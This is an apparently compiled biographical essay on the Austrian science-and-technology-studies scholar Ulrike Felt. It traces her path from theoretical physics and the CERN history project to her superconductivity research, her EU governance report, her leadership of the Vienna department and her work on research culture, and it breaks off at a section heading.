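# Ulrike Felt: from theoretical physics to science and technology studies in Vienna

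## Physics in Vienna and the history of CERN, to 1988

Ulrike Felt (born 1957) is an Austrian scholar of science and technology studies (STS), the interdisciplinary study of how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. She has been Professor of Science and Technology Studies at the University of Vienna since 1999. According to her official university biography, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Ulrike Felt*, she took a doctorate in theoretical physics at Vienna in 1983. She then worked for five years at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in a team that studied the laboratory itself. In 1997 she obtained her habilitation in science studies and the sociology of science, a post-doctoral qualification that in Austria entitles a scholar to teach a subject independently and traditionally leads to a professorship.

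STS draws on sociology, political science, communication research and other disciplines, and its practitioners ask questions about research that researchers seldom ask about their own work. For example, universities and funding bodies now expect scientists to show what "impact" their results will have. An STS scholar would ask where that expectation came from and how it changes the problems that scientists choose. Climate policy raises similar questions. The University of Oxford (2026), introducing an interview with the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff, described "climate" as both a state of the world and a problem that calls for a response. Asking how countries might reach a climate accord therefore involves both facts and obligations.

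### A physics student in the 1970s

Felt herself is the main source for her student years. Hadaia (2022) interviewed her for the University of Vienna's podcast in *Audimax Podcast mit Ulrike Felt*, and the university's *Transkript des Audimax Podcast mit Ulrike Felt* contains her recollections in German. Felt arrived in the mid-1970s to study physics and mathematics because they interested her. She says she was not concerned at the time with what she could do with either subject afterwards.

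Vienna had no formal study plan like today's. Students could take a wide variety of courses and also had to pass the Philosophikum, an examination in philosophy. Felt recalls that people talked less about interdisciplinary work than they do now, but could do more of it. Later reforms, she says, "disciplined" university study in both senses of the word. She concedes that this had advantages, since everyone now knows what a graduate should be able to do.

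The doctorate was just as informal. Students could start one directly, without first taking separate bachelor's and master's degrees as they do now, though they faced plenty of other hurdles. There were no paid posts for doctoral students. People regarded a doctorate as a private matter, and in Felt's experience of physics, the path to a scientific career began only afterwards. This may help to explain her next step, because a new doctor of physics in 1983 was not yet on a fixed career track.

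Felt was speaking about forty years after the event, and she was using the 1970s as a freer contrast in an argument about academic careers today. She is much less nostalgic about who got into the university. She dates her arrival to 1975, the year of a new Austrian university law, and remembers a time of upheaval, when the university was trying to open itself, give students a say in its affairs and bring in more women. Politicians also wanted more workers' children to study. Felt herself belonged to the first generation of her family to attend a university. She says that the people at the university still do not reflect the society around it, and that universities could never have changed this alone, because schools set children on their paths much earlier.

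The other public event she recalls is the dispute over Zwentendorf, a nuclear power station on the Danube. Austria had finished building the plant when a narrow majority of voters refused, in a referendum in November 1978, to let it start up, and it never produced nuclear power. Felt calls herself a child of the Zwentendorf generation and says that she lived through the whole controversy as a student, while the environmental movement was growing around it. She connects it with her lasting concern with the balance between what innovations achieve and what they leave behind, and nuclear waste is one of the subjects of her present research. But she made this connection in 2022, while explaining a new project. The dispute did not turn her away from physics at the time, and she finished a doctorate in it in 1983.

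The European Forum Alpbach's CV, *Dr. Ulrike Felt*, has the most exact description of Felt's doctorate, which was in theoretical high-energy physics with mathematics as the minor subject. High-energy physics is the study of the smallest constituents of matter and the forces between them, and its theorists calculate what experimenters should see when particles collide. Neither this CV nor the university's biography includes the title of her dissertation.

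### From physics to its history

Felt worked on the history of CERN and did no physics there. In the University of Vienna podcast, she says that after her dissertation she joined, by chance, a team at CERN that was studying the history of this first large European research infrastructure. That work led her into the history of science, and from there into the study of science more broadly. Some lists of her posts could suggest that she went to CERN as a high-energy physicist. Academia Europaea's *Ulrike Felt* lists her as a research associate there from 1983 to 1988, with no further detail. CSaP's *Professor Dr Ulrike Felt*, a biography at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, says she spent nearly five years among historians of science and that her interests shifted during that time.

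All these accounts come from Felt or from institutions that rely on what she tells them. They agree on the dates and order of events, and they describe a gradual change that began with a job, without mentioning any quarrel with physics.

The job grew out of a 1979 proposal to CERN's Committee of Council to record the laboratory's history while people who had witnessed its creation were still alive, according to CERN's summary of the project. An advisory committee then had the task of setting up a team of European historians of science. Several member countries paid for the work through voluntary contributions outside CERN's budget. The historians were therefore not on the laboratory's payroll, but their money still came from its member states, and the initiative had come from inside the organisation.

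Armin Hermann, John Krige and Dominique Pestre were the other central members of the team. Lanfranco Belloni contributed a chapter on Italy to the first volume, and L. Weiss joined as a co-author for the second. Felt published as Ulrike Mersits in those years, so catalogues from the 1980s do not list her under "Felt".

The historians first issued their findings as preliminary reports. AIP's *European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN) reports* describes the series as covering CERN's prehistory, its founding and the early involvement of individual member states. According to a notice at the front of a late example, Pestre (1992), *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s*, the team sent drafts to historians and scientists to provoke discussion, invited criticism, and forbade anyone to cite the text without the author's permission. Physicists who had taken part in the events could therefore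 correct a draft before it became a chapter, but they could also press their own version of what had happened.

### Felt's chapters

Felt's share of the work was close to her training. *Construction of the CERN Synchro-Cyclotron (1952-1957)* (Mersits, 1984) covers the smaller of CERN's first two accelerators. *High-Energy physics from 1945 to 1952/53* (Mersits) covers the state of the discipline before the laboratory existed. Both subjects also have chapters in the finished history.

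*History of CERN, I* (Hermann, Belloni and colleagues, 1987) covers the launching of the organisation between 1949 and 1954 in 622 pages. *History of CERN, II* (Hermann, Weiss and colleagues, 1990) covers the building and running of the laboratory up to 1965 in another 902 pages.

Felt wrote the opening chapter of Volume I, on how high-energy physics grew out of the study of cosmic rays and atomic nuclei. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and before the war they were physicists' main source of very high-energy particles. Accelerators gave experimenters a supply they could control, but each new machine cost more. Her chapter begins with what physicists knew about elementary particles in 1945 and 1946, then describes how the war had changed the institutions of nuclear physics and which accelerators were built or planned after it. She follows the experiments up to 1953. A separate part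 covers the theorists, from the first Shelter Island conference, a small American meeting in 1947, to the Rochester conferences, which became the field's regular gatherings. The chapter gives the scientific half of the explanation for CERN, since readers need to understand why physicists wanted such expensive machines before asking why governments agreed to buy one.

In Volume II, *The 600 MeV synchro-cyclotron* (Mersits 1990) expanded on Felt's 1984 study of the accelerator. A synchro-cyclotron uses an alternating voltage to drive protons round in a magnetic field. As the protons approach the speed of light, they begin to lag behind the voltage, so the machine lowers the voltage's frequency to match. CERN's synchro-cyclotron reached 600 million electronvolts. The Proton Synchrotron, built alongside it, reached 28 billion and was the main reason for having a European laboratory. Felt's 44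 pages cover the synchro-cyclotron's construction and its place in the scientific programme. According to the synopsis on AbeBooks, the volume also examines CERN's organisation under its first four directors-general.

In 1988, two years before this second volume appeared, Felt left Geneva for a new institute in Vienna led by the sociologist Helga Nowotny. Krige edited a third volume in 1996, in which scientists, not historians, wrote the chapters on physics and engineering.

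### Why European states built a laboratory together

Participants told CERN's story before historians did. Lew Kowarski, one of the laboratory's pioneers, recorded the main facts in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* while the pioneers still remembered them clearly. CERN's public account, *Origins*, still centres on such people. It describes how a handful of visionary scientists, including Kowarski and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, imagined a laboratory that would unite European scientists and let them share the growing cost of nuclear physics.

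The team of the 1980s described a slower process with more conflict. The chapters by Mersits, Pestre and Krige begin with several separate suggestions. Two proposals for European collaboration date from November 1949, a cultural conference in Lausanne took up the idea that December, and UNESCO's general conference discussed it in Florence in June 1950. Pestre describes how these initiatives merged in the second half of 1950. Some months of "informed optimism" were followed by a "period of conflict" in late 1951, when a rival programme emerged. Bohr and others, with British sympathy, preferred to start with existing institutes rather than a large new machine. Governments agreed on a provisional council in February 1952. Twelve states signed the founding convention in Paris in the summer of 1953, according to CERN's *Where did it all begin?*

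Over 200 pages of the first volume cover decisions in individual countries. Pestre wrote on France, Belloni on Italy, Hermann on West Germany and Krige, at the greatest length, on Britain, which held back at first and joined only after its physicists had split over the question. This arrangement is part of the explanation, because separate chapters on each government, its scientists and its politics make it hard to treat "Europe" as a single actor that wanted unity.

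Krige and Pestre wrote the last chapter as a synthesis. They begin with what they call the classical interpretation of CERN's origins, then examine each group involved in the founding. Physicists are one group, and high-level science administrators and some diplomats are another. Together these groups make up what Krige and Pestre call the "CERN lobby". They discuss the member states' reactions and the motives inside governments separately, since a minister could approve the laboratory for reasons that had little to do with the lobby's. They also discuss suspicions that CERN was an American puppet and that it had military importance. The second suspicion was awkward because CERN's convention rules out any work for military requirements.

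The American role in CERN's origins was still disputed in 2005. At Florence, Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, had championed the idea of a European laboratory, and Krige (2005), in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, insisted that Rabi had a foreign-policy agenda. Krige was replying to two readers of his *Physics Today* article, and the disagreement was partly about credit, including the roles of the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi and the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont. He answered that the 1987 volume had already weighed the many contributions at length, and recommended it to one critic who seemed not to know it.

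Røstvik's Manchester thesis on artists at CERN, *At the Edge of their Universe* (2016), uses Volume I as a reference for the list of founders and the main steps of the founding. Historians also still write about CERN and European unity. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025) treats the laboratory as a founding myth of European science diplomacy, and *Science for Europe*, a paper given at a history of science conference in July 2026, returned to the founders' hope that CERN would contribute to a united Europe.

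### A second look, in 2022

More than thirty years after leaving Geneva, Felt returned to the subject of CERN with Kamiel Mobach. In *On the Entanglement of Science and Europe at CERN*, Mobach and Felt (2022) analysed the stories that CERN has told about its own identity over nearly seven decades. Their guiding idea is coproduction, the STS term for how scientific and political orders, here particle physics and Europe, take shape together.

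Mobach and Felt found that CERN had reversed the relation between science and Europe in how it presented itself. For about three decades it presented science as a means to European unity, a common language and shared roots through which a continent divided by the war could come together again. Since roughly 1990 it has called itself a "laboratory for the world". Europe is now the means, with CERN offering global physics a particular European way of working together. Mobach and Felt argue that such a shift has practical effects because it changes which justifications and courses of action are open to the organisation.

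In the 1980s, Krige, Pestre and their colleagues investigated who had brought CERN about and why, testing the received story against the archives. Mobach and Felt study the received story itself. They are less interested in whether science really united Europe than in when CERN said it did and when it stopped saying so. Their evidence suits this question but is weak for the earlier one, because an organisation's account of itself shows what its leaders thought worth claiming in a given decade, but not why a French or British government agreed to pay in 1953.

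## Return to Vienna, the professorship and European policy advice, 1988 to 2007

Felt joined Vienna's new Institut für Wissenschaftstheorie und Wissenschaftsforschung in 1988, about a year after Helga Nowotny became a professor there. The name refers to both the philosophy of science, which deals with what makes scientific reasoning sound, and the social study of science. English-language biographies translate the institute's name in several ways.

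Nowotny had come to the subject from law. She told the political scientist Pieter Leroy, in *Helga Nowotny* (Nowotny and Leroy, 2009), that she first became curious about experts as a young assistant professor of criminology at Vienna. She wanted to know how experts who testified in court influenced sentences, and what biases affected their work. She then took a second doctorate, in sociology, at Columbia University in New York. Back in Austria in the 1970s, she heard from a physicist friend that a ministry was about to start an information campaign on nuclear energy, and she studied the controversy as it happened. The campaign needed more anti-nuclear experts than could be found, which Nowotny attributed to Austria's history and to the institutions in which its scientists worked. Felt had lived through the same controversy, over Zwentendorf, as a physics student.

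The European Forum Alpbach lists Felt as an externally funded researcher in her first year at the institute and as an assistant professor from 1989 to 1997. Her main study of those years, written with Nowotny, was again about physics, but it covered events that were only a year or two old.

### The superconductivity study

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a critical temperature. Until 1986 physicists knew of no material that could do this above about 23 kelvin, or minus 250 degrees Celsius. Then Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, found a ceramic oxide that could. Rowell (1991), in *High‐Temperature Superconductivity*, writes that the moment many in the field remember came in early December 1986, when experimenters from Tokyo announced at a meeting in Boston that they had confirmed the result. An oxide discovered in 1987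 worked above 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that older superconductors needed. Rowell describes a frenetic year or so that peaked at the American Physical Society's meeting in March 1987. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that year. Bednorz was wary of the excitement, and Cartwright (2018), in *Temperatures rising*, quotes him as saying in 1988 that it was "better to keep the optimism on a low level".

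Nowotny and Felt (1997), in *After the Breakthrough*, studied how this discovery turned into a research field with its own programmes, budgets and public. Foner (1998) describes their methods in *Science in the Limelight*, a review for *Physics Today*. Nowotny and Felt carried out 70 interviews in 1988 and 1989 with university researchers, science administrators and people from funding bodies and industry. They visited sites in Switzerland, Germany and Austria, and extended their observations to the Netherlands in 1990. They also spent a week in one laboratory in each of the first three countries, watching how the researchers communicated and what everyday problems they faced, and attended a conference on the new materials at Stanford. In addition, they used news reports and scientific publications.

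The CERN historians had questioned people about events some thirty years earlier. The physicists whom Nowotny and Felt met were still competing for grants, so their memories were fresh, but they also had something to gain from how others told the story. The book compares seven countries, but the fieldwork covered four, so the accounts of Japan, Britain and the United States presumably depend more on documents.

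Foner recalls that by 1986 the Cold War was winding down and both governments and companies were spending less on science. Researchers therefore promoted the new superconductors to funding agencies by promising economically important technologies. Countries with existing programmes on conventional superconductors responded in a more coordinated way than those starting from nothing. Attempts to involve industry had mixed results.

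Nowotny and Felt gave 55 of the book's 210 pages to these national programmes. They open that chapter, *Academic research, science policy, and the industrial connection* (online edition 2009), by observing that people usually see science policy as a framework around research that sets priorities and hands out money, and rarely as part of the core of science. Superconductivity fits that view poorly, because the physicists themselves were pressing for the programmes that would fund them. Nowotny and Felt also discuss a disagreement among policy analysts. Some thought science policy was becoming international, while others thought cross-border cooperation and private money were taking science out of national control altogether. Nowotny and Felt answer that cooperation at one level does not rule out competition at another. This fits superconductivity, where governments talked about a race while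 physicists checked each other's results across borders.

The American media covered the discovery more heavily and for longer than media elsewhere. They exaggerated the coming changes in technology and markets, made heroes of a few scientists and regularly described the work as a race between nations or rivals. They also let scientists publish quickly, by press release. European journalists, by contrast, wrote about the scientists impersonally and tended to keep to the facts.

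Foner, a physicist at MIT who had worked on superconductors for more than three decades, thought the book would be of long-term value to scientists and policy makers. His one real complaint was that "collusion", which Nowotny and Felt use in several places for the dealings between scientists, funders and the media, might be too strong a word. He wrote that specialists in conventional superconductors could have told everyone that applications would take many years, but others did not hear them or ignored them, and most people in the discussion did not understand the practical side. As an example, he described asking roughly a thousand physicists and engineers in 1994 how much energy an ordinary 500-mile power line loses. Most guessed 20 to 30 per cent, but the answer is about 3 per cent, which leaves a superconducting line very little to save. This is good evidence that many people believed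 the promises out of ignorance, but it is a weaker defence of the funders, because sober advice was available and they did not act on it.

The publisher also quoted praise from other reviews. Pierre Papon, in *Research Policy*, found the book a very clear account of a discovery and its effect on policy, and John Ziman, in *Nature*, called it thoughtful.

Felt published "Fabricating Scientific Success Stories" in the journal *Public Understanding of Science* four years before the book. The same issue carried a short article by Nowotny and Felt on how science meets the public. "Fabricating" can mean building something or making it up, and the superconductivity story has some of both. The discovery was real and the Tokyo group had quickly confirmed it, but the new industries existed only in forecasts. Physicists, officials and reporters all helped to present the discovery and the forecasts as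 a single success.

Nowotny was also a co-author of a much better-known book, *The New Production of Knowledge* (1994). It describes a shift towards "Mode 2" research, in which temporary teams from several disciplines define problems together with the people who will use the results. Critics objected that this was nothing new, or that the book had no theory. Nowotny told Leroy that she and her co-authors had been open about writing an essay, and in parts a manifesto. *After the Breakthrough* is much narrower in scope, but readers can see the basis for its claims.

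Felt, Nowotny and Klaus Taschwer also wrote a German textbook, *Wissenschaftsforschung. Eine Einführung* (1995), an introduction to the social study of science.

### Professor and editor

Nowotny left for the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology (ETH) in Zurich in 1996. The following year Felt obtained her habilitation and went to Strasbourg, where she held a professorship until 1998 at GERSULP, a group at the Université Louis Pasteur that studied the sciences. The University of Vienna made her an associate professor in 1997 and a full professor in 1999. The European Forum Alpbach, Academia Europaea and the university's biography of her all give the 1999 date. The transcript of the university's 2022 podcast lists her as professor "since 1990", but this is probably a slip, because she was an assistant professor then.

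From July 2002 to June 2007 Felt edited *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, the journal of the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), the field's international learned society. Nowotny had published an article there in 1980 on the experts in Austria's nuclear debate. The editor decides which manuscripts to send to referees, chooses the referees, and makes the decision when they disagree. Referees in STS often disagree, because a historian, an anthropologist and a political scientist may have different ideas of what counts as good evidence. Over five years an editor's decisions affect what younger scholars think the field is about. Felt also sat on the society's board from 2002 to 2004, and 4S honoured her in 2007 for her work as editor.

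By then she was also advising the European Union. She was a member of the European Research Advisory Board, which advised the European Commission on research policy and which Nowotny chaired until early 2006. According to the Vienna biography, Felt also "co-chaired" an expert group on science and governance with Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science. The title page of the group's report lists Wynne as chairman and Felt as rapporteur, the member responsible for the text. In practice the difference may have been small. Wynne wrote in the preface that his chairing had been rather indulgent and that Felt "always pulled us back on track".

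### What the Commission asked

The Commission's research directorate wanted an analysis of the "growing uneasiness which affects the relations between science and society", and ideas for bringing technical expertise and public concerns together. The timing was linked to the next round of European research funding. In 2000 the Union had also adopted the Lisbon Agenda, which aimed to make it the world's leading knowledge-based economy by 2010, and officials feared that public hostility to new technology would hinder this. The dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops had been going on since the mid-1990s.

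The group first met in July 2005 and held five meetings of about two days each. Its members included Sheila Jasanoff, the French sociologist Michel Callon and other STS scholars, as well as lawyers and people from labour and public-interest organisations. Felt and Wynne wrote the first full draft in the summer of 2006. Smaller groups then redrafted the chapters, sometimes radically, and each chapter went through at least three revisions. The philosopher Isabelle Stengers took part but did not sign the final text, and Wynne does not say why.

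Felt, Wynne and colleagues (2007), in *Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously*, began by rejecting their mandate's diagnosis of general public mistrust of science. They found that Europeans accept most science, often with enthusiasm, but object to particular technologies. Opinion polls showed the same combination of overall trust and specific worries. This surprised promoters of new technologies, but to the group it suggested that the public was being rational.

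They thought officials had misunderstood the objections. Someone who doubts a GM crop may be asking who needs it, who profits, and whether anyone could cope if the experts had overlooked something. Regulators answer with an estimate of the probability of harm. When that fails to persuade people, regulators conclude that the public does not understand risk, and people then resent being dismissed as well.

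Felt and colleagues trace the habit to a model that the US National Research Council set out in 1983 and that European regulators largely followed. In this model, scientists first carry out a "risk assessment", which is supposed to contain only facts. Politicians and officials then carry out "risk management", which takes values and costs into account. The group objects that values already shape the assessment, because somebody has to choose which harms to count, in what units and compared with what alternatives. Nobody outside the expert committee has a say in these choices. The group similarly criticises the Union's ethics committees for acting as experts who discover the right answer to a question that citizens ought to debate.

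The polls support this argument's claim that general mistrust is a myth, but they cannot show that the conduct of institutions causes the particular conflicts. For that, the group relied on about two decades of STS research, including studies by its own members, so a sceptical official could reasonably have asked for a more independent test.

### Promises and collective experiments

The chapter on innovation contrasts two ways of organising it. Felt and colleagues call the dominant one the "economics of technoscientific promises". Its promoters promise that an emerging technology will solve human problems such as disease or pollution, and use that promise to attract money and talent. They also say that the world is in a race and that latecomers will get nothing. Researchers patent early, and citizens are expected not to interfere now and to become happy customers later.

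The group thought promises could be useful, because a new technology needs people who believe in it before it works, and investors who want quick returns would kill it off. But promoters who promise too much set off cycles of hype and disappointment, and politicians who join in can no longer judge the technology on the public's behalf. The group also noticed that promoters tell investors and patent offices that a technology is completely new, while telling worried citizens that it is just what people have always done.

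Much of this would fit superconductor research in 1987, when physicists raised money on the promise of new industries and newspapers reported a race. But the resemblance can't be credited to Felt alone, because Wynne does not say who drafted which chapter, and the innovation chapter also cites work by Callon and another member, Arie Rip.

The alternative is "collective experimentation", in which people concerned about a problem try things out together and work out their goals as they go. Open-source software is the best-known example. Others include patients' associations that take part in medical research and French farmers who breed plants with scientists. These groups need different rules on intellectual property, because a patent can stop the exchange of knowledge they depend on. Open-source programmers solved this with a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the code.

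Felt and colleagues wanted a European knowledge society that would rest on such experiments in the long term, with technological promises that "should help, not lead". They acknowledged that this kind of innovation is slow and loosely coordinated, that some people will wait for others to do the work, and that nobody can be sure the participants will pass on what they learn. In nanotechnology, where officials were anxious to avoid another GM dispute, the group had so far seen little more than good intentions. It called the Lisbon target of spending 3 per cent of national income on research irrelevant and misleading, because the target leaves out what the money is for.

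### Recommendations and objections

The report ends with 17 recommendations. The first would add a "fourth hurdle" for products. Regulators normally ask whether a product works, whether it is safe and whether it harms the environment, and Felt and colleagues wanted them to ask about its social benefits as well. Regulators usually assume that a product is beneficial because a company wants to sell it, although they routinely calculate what regulation costs. There was one precedent in radiation protection, where the rules already required a justification for exposing people to risk.

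Under another proposal, advisory committees would present several options instead of a single recommendation and state the conditions under which each one holds. A minister would then have to choose openly and could no longer attribute the decision to science. Felt and colleagues also wanted the Commission to revise its 2000 policy on the precautionary principle, so that caution would apply when experts assess a risk as well as when officials manage it. Regional authorities could take over some decisions, for instance on radioactive waste sites. A new "Community Research Council" would connect citizens' groups that needed research with scientists who could help.

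The group answered some objections in advance, including the claim that scholars who call scientific knowledge "socially constructed" must think it reflects whatever people want to believe. Felt and colleagues called this a persistent fallacy. They replied that nature constrains what scientists can find, but people still decide how to frame a problem and which parts of it to study.

Wynne apologised for the report being hard to read, "but only up to a point", because some of the difficulty came from unfamiliar ideas. The group's members had disagreed about whether to aim for quick or lasting influence, and Wynne preferred slow influence to quick recognition that hid the real problems. That is a reasonable preference for a scholar, but the report was addressed to busy officials. The group did not expect the Commission to take up even most of its recommendations.

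Leroy's interview with Nowotny was not about the report, but he raised a more practical objection that is relevant to it. He said that public participation had spread all over Europe in two decades but seemed to have had minimal effect. Nowotny saw more change than he did, for example in the influence of patients on medicine. But she agreed that legal and administrative procedures in environmental policy had not adapted to use what citizens' forums produced. Several of the report's recommendations already addressed this problem by proposing changes to the procedures.

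The Commission published the report in March 2007 and presented it at a European conference that June, according to *Science and Governance*, a project page from Aarhus University, the institution of another group member, Karen Siune. An Italian edition followed in 2008, and the Bassetti Foundation celebrated it with an invited seminar in Milan on 15 February, according to the foundation's own *Science and Governance* (2008). Wynne opened the seminar, and Mariachiara Tallacchini, who had also belonged to the expert group, chaired it with Piero Bassetti, so this was a friendly audience. Even so, the discussion turned to the lack of procedures and tools for bringing opposing views of science and technology together, according to the foundation's *New rites for democracy* (2008).

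## The Vienna department and the deanship, 2004 to 2024

In 2004 the social study of science at Vienna separated from the philosophy of science, with which it had shared Nowotny's institute. Austrian universities were reorganising at the time, because a 2002 law that took full effect in 2004 let them decide their own internal structure. Felt became the first head of the new department, which she ran while also editing the 4S journal and writing for the Commission. It was called the Department of Social Studies of Science until at least 2013. The present name adds technology in both English and German (Institut für Wissenschafts- und Technikforschung).

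The philosophers of science now have their own research area, but its subject matter still overlaps with that of science and technology studies. According to the University of Vienna's *Willkommen am Forschungsbereich Wissenschaftsphilosophie!*, they work on the theory of knowledge, the philosophy of particular sciences, and the ethics and politics of technology, and they often draw on the sociology of science.

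Felt was the founding head of the department in 2004, but she did not found STS at Vienna, where Nowotny's institute came first. The University of Vienna's *30 Jahre Wissenschafts- und Technikforschung an der Universität Wien* reports that the department celebrated thirty years of STS at the university in March 2018, which puts the beginning in about 1988. The University of Vienna (2017) announced Nowotny as one of four special guests for the celebration. In the University of Vienna podcast of 2022, Felt said that she had helped to shape and build the department. The Society for Social Studies of Science's *Bernal Prize 2026* credits her with a central role in building and leading STS at Vienna. She was also the founding president of the Austrian Society for Science and Technology Studies, which she led until 2017.

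Felt gave up the headship in 2014, when she became dean, and held it again from 2018 to 2024. Maximilian Fochler, who had been her deputy and had published with her since 2008, was head by June 2025. His message to colleagues that month, *Full professor in Science and Technology Studies, University of Vienna* (Fochler, 2025), advertised a new chair as an opportunity for the department to grow and named Sarah Davies as his deputy. Davies had edited a book on science communication with Felt in 2020. By 1 November 2026 Davies was head, with Nina Klimburg-Witjes as deputy, according to the University of Vienna's staff directory, *Department of Science and Technology Studies*. By headcount, the directory lists 38 team members, including Felt, as well as seven lecturers and three student staff. Felt's page on the department's website still has "Head of the Department" under her name, although the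 biography below it gives 2024 as the end of her headship.

### The master's programme

The department's master's programme, "Science-Technology-Society", began in 2009. Felt led its development and was responsible for it until 2014. The two-year programme is in English and leads to a Master of Arts, according to *Master in Science*, an entry on WiHo-Forschung, a German website for research on higher education. Its aim is to train people who understand how knowledge and technology affect the ways we communicate, work, travel and look after our health, and how those ways of living affect technology in turn.

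Although the field had separated from philosophy in 2004, the programme still shared a directorate of studies with sociology, a much older discipline. The European Forum Alpbach lists Felt in those years as deputy director of studies for sociology, responsible for the new master's. Fochler held the same post while he was head of department in 2025.

*The Science in Society Laboratories*, a conference paper by Fochler, Schikowitz and colleagues, including Felt, describes a course format at the department built around a current controversy, such as the use of the weedkiller glyphosate or of gene-drive mosquitoes, which carry an engineered gene that spreads through a wild population. Students first map the dispute and learn how researchers and regulators produce and control the technology. They then use their findings to recommend a course of action, and present it to different audiences. The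 recommendation is the unusual part, since STS scholars are practised at explaining why each side in a controversy believes what it does, and a student can do that well without saying what a ministry should decide.

Felt and her colleagues won the university's UNIVIE Teaching Award in 2014 for their work on the programme, and the Ars Docendi, Austria's state prize for excellent teaching, in 2015. In the podcast, Felt said she disliked the German word for teaching, *Lehre*, because it suggests that knowledge passes in only one direction. She called her students her yardstick because they question what she says and give her a regular reality check.

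She also thinks a bachelor's degree will soon be a basic requirement for many jobs, as the Matura, the Austrian school-leaving examination, was long ago. Many students will leave university with no further degree, so she thinks their three years should give them a broad sense of how researchers produce knowledge and what questions to ask about a new development. In her view, universities missed the chance to arrange this when they adopted the European system of bachelor's and master's degrees, and they still tend to treat the bachelor's as a first step towards specialising.

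### Vice-dean and dean

Felt was vice-dean of the Faculty of Social Sciences, responsible for research, in 2012/13 and 2013/14. She then served two two-year terms as dean, from 2014/15 to 2017/18. *Ulrike Felt, Univ.-Prof. Dr*, an entry on the University of Vienna's history website, gives these dates, and they match her CVs. Reference pages that still call her dean are about eight years out of date.

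For two years she had been head of department and vice-dean while still responsible for the master's programme. A University of Nottingham biography describes her as holding the first two posts.

A dean at Vienna runs a faculty under the rectorate, the university's executive. Much of the job is negotiating with the rectorate over the faculty's goals, money and posts, and then settling competing claims from its departments. The dean's powers are limited, because directors of studies look after the degree programmes and the rector chooses new professors from a committee's shortlist.

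The clearest result of Felt's first term is a research platform on responsible research, which she founded in 2015. Her effect on the faculty itself is harder to determine. In 2022 she said that the faculty had done a lot of catching up and had reached parity between women and men among its professors, although she had no reliable figures to hand. Professors stay for decades, so appointments made during her deanship must have contributed to this balance, but committees and rectors also had a say in them, and she took no credit for them.

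Felt said that universities have always changed slowly, and that some people think this is why they have survived so much. She had learned at the university that anyone who wants to change one needs staying power and a strategy for raising the same problem again and again. She admitted that this must sound cynical to people stuck in a bad position now.

### Epistemic living spaces

Felt also studied academic life while helping to administer it. In 2009 she edited *Knowing and Living in Academic Research*, a volume comparing research cultures in Europe, and around the same time she introduced the idea of an "epistemic living space". She and Fochler defined it in 2010 as researchers' individual or shared perceptions and retellings of the structures, reasons, people and values that guide and limit what they can do. This includes what they try to find out and how they behave towards others, inside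 and outside science.

Because living spaces depend on researchers' perceptions, two people with identical contracts can have different ones. For example, two postdoctoral researchers in the same laboratory might each have two years left on a contract. One believes that only a quick publication will lead to another job and picks a safe problem. The other has already decided to leave academia and tries something that will probably fail. They will learn different things, which is why Felt calls the space "epistemic". A change in career rules can alter what researchers find out, even if nobody intended it to.

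Interviews are the natural way to study perceptions, since a researcher has to ask people about them. An interview can show how a scientist makes sense of a choice, but it can't easily show that the contract caused that choice, because people also make their decisions sound reasonable afterwards.

In a 2012 article, "Growing Into What?", Felt and three colleagues applied this interest to early-stage researchers doing transdisciplinary work, in which scholars from several fields collaborate with people outside the university. Students on such projects have no obvious profession to grow into, whereas a doctoral student in chemistry becomes a chemist, with chemists to judge the work and chemistry departments to apply to. Felt said in the podcast that her research had partly been about the broader problem that interdisciplinary work needs different structures, timetables and career patterns from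 the ones universities have.

Young researchers also told Felt in interviews for her projects that they were not sure they would still have chosen research if they had known what it was really like. She didn't say how many. Felt partly blamed the way scientists and journalists talk about research. Reports that a scientist "has found" something are mostly harmless individually, but together they leave out the false starts and abandoned ideas, so people join the profession with unrealistic expectations. The same picture of research did damage during the Covid-19 pandemic, she argued, when the public expected immediate, certain answers and saw experts disagreeing. Felt wanted scientists to spend less effort on communicating results and more on explaining how they reach them.

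She and Fochler had addressed a related question in a 2012 chapter on the "tacit governance effects" of public communication. They argued that communicating with the public, usually considered something scientists do after the research, can also steer researchers by changing their idea of what a good scientist should do.

### Responsible research and a set of cards

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a European policy idea that researchers should consider the social aims and effects of their work while they are doing it. Finding the time to do so is an obvious difficulty. According to Academia Europaea, Felt's platform, "Responsible Research and Innovation in Academic Practice", brought together social scientists and members of the life-sciences community. An October 2016 event, listed in the University of Vienna's *Archive Events*, was titled "Making Space and Taking Time" for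 responsible research. Her work on living spaces has a similar concern, because scientists who see no room for reflection are unlikely to do much of it, even when funding requires it.

The platform probably closed in 2024. According to Felt's University of Vienna biography, the most specific account, she led it until it ended that year. Two other sources give earlier dates for the end of her leadership. The European Forum Alpbach's CV gives 2018, but that was probably just the year of the CV. Her Academia Europaea entry gives 2022. Felt last edited that entry in November 2025, but she evidently didn't check every date, because it also lists her headship of the department as both over and continuing.

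Felt also had a related interest in research integrity, and from February 2017 to February 2021 she had a project called "Borderlands of Good Scientific Practice". The title suggests that a list of forbidden acts would not have been enough for her. Universities can punish someone who invents data or copies a text, but it is less clear what they should do about a supervisor who expects to be an author on every paper, or a student who leaves out an awkward measurement on the advice of everyone in the group. Felt gave an interview to two podcasters when plagiarism had been in the Austrian news, and according to The Science Slot Machine's *Special Feature* she told them that there was more to discuss than plagiarism. They also talked about who is responsible for bad science, which is hard to answer if research is a collective enterprise.

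In 2022 Felt and Florentine Frantz published a method for having such discussions, called RESPONSE_ABILITY, in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*. The name splits "responsibility" into the ability to respond, which the method aims to strengthen in researchers by using cards to prompt discussion. Ten years earlier, Felt and three colleagues had presented a card-based method for members of the public to debate emerging technologies. In both methods, the cards present a range of views and situations before anyone speaks, so a citizen doesn't need to be an expert to begin, and a doctoral student can bring up a problem without accusing a colleague or confessing to anything. Such a conversation can make people more willing to raise a difficulty, but it can't protect them if the person they need to challenge also decides on their next contract.

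### University careers

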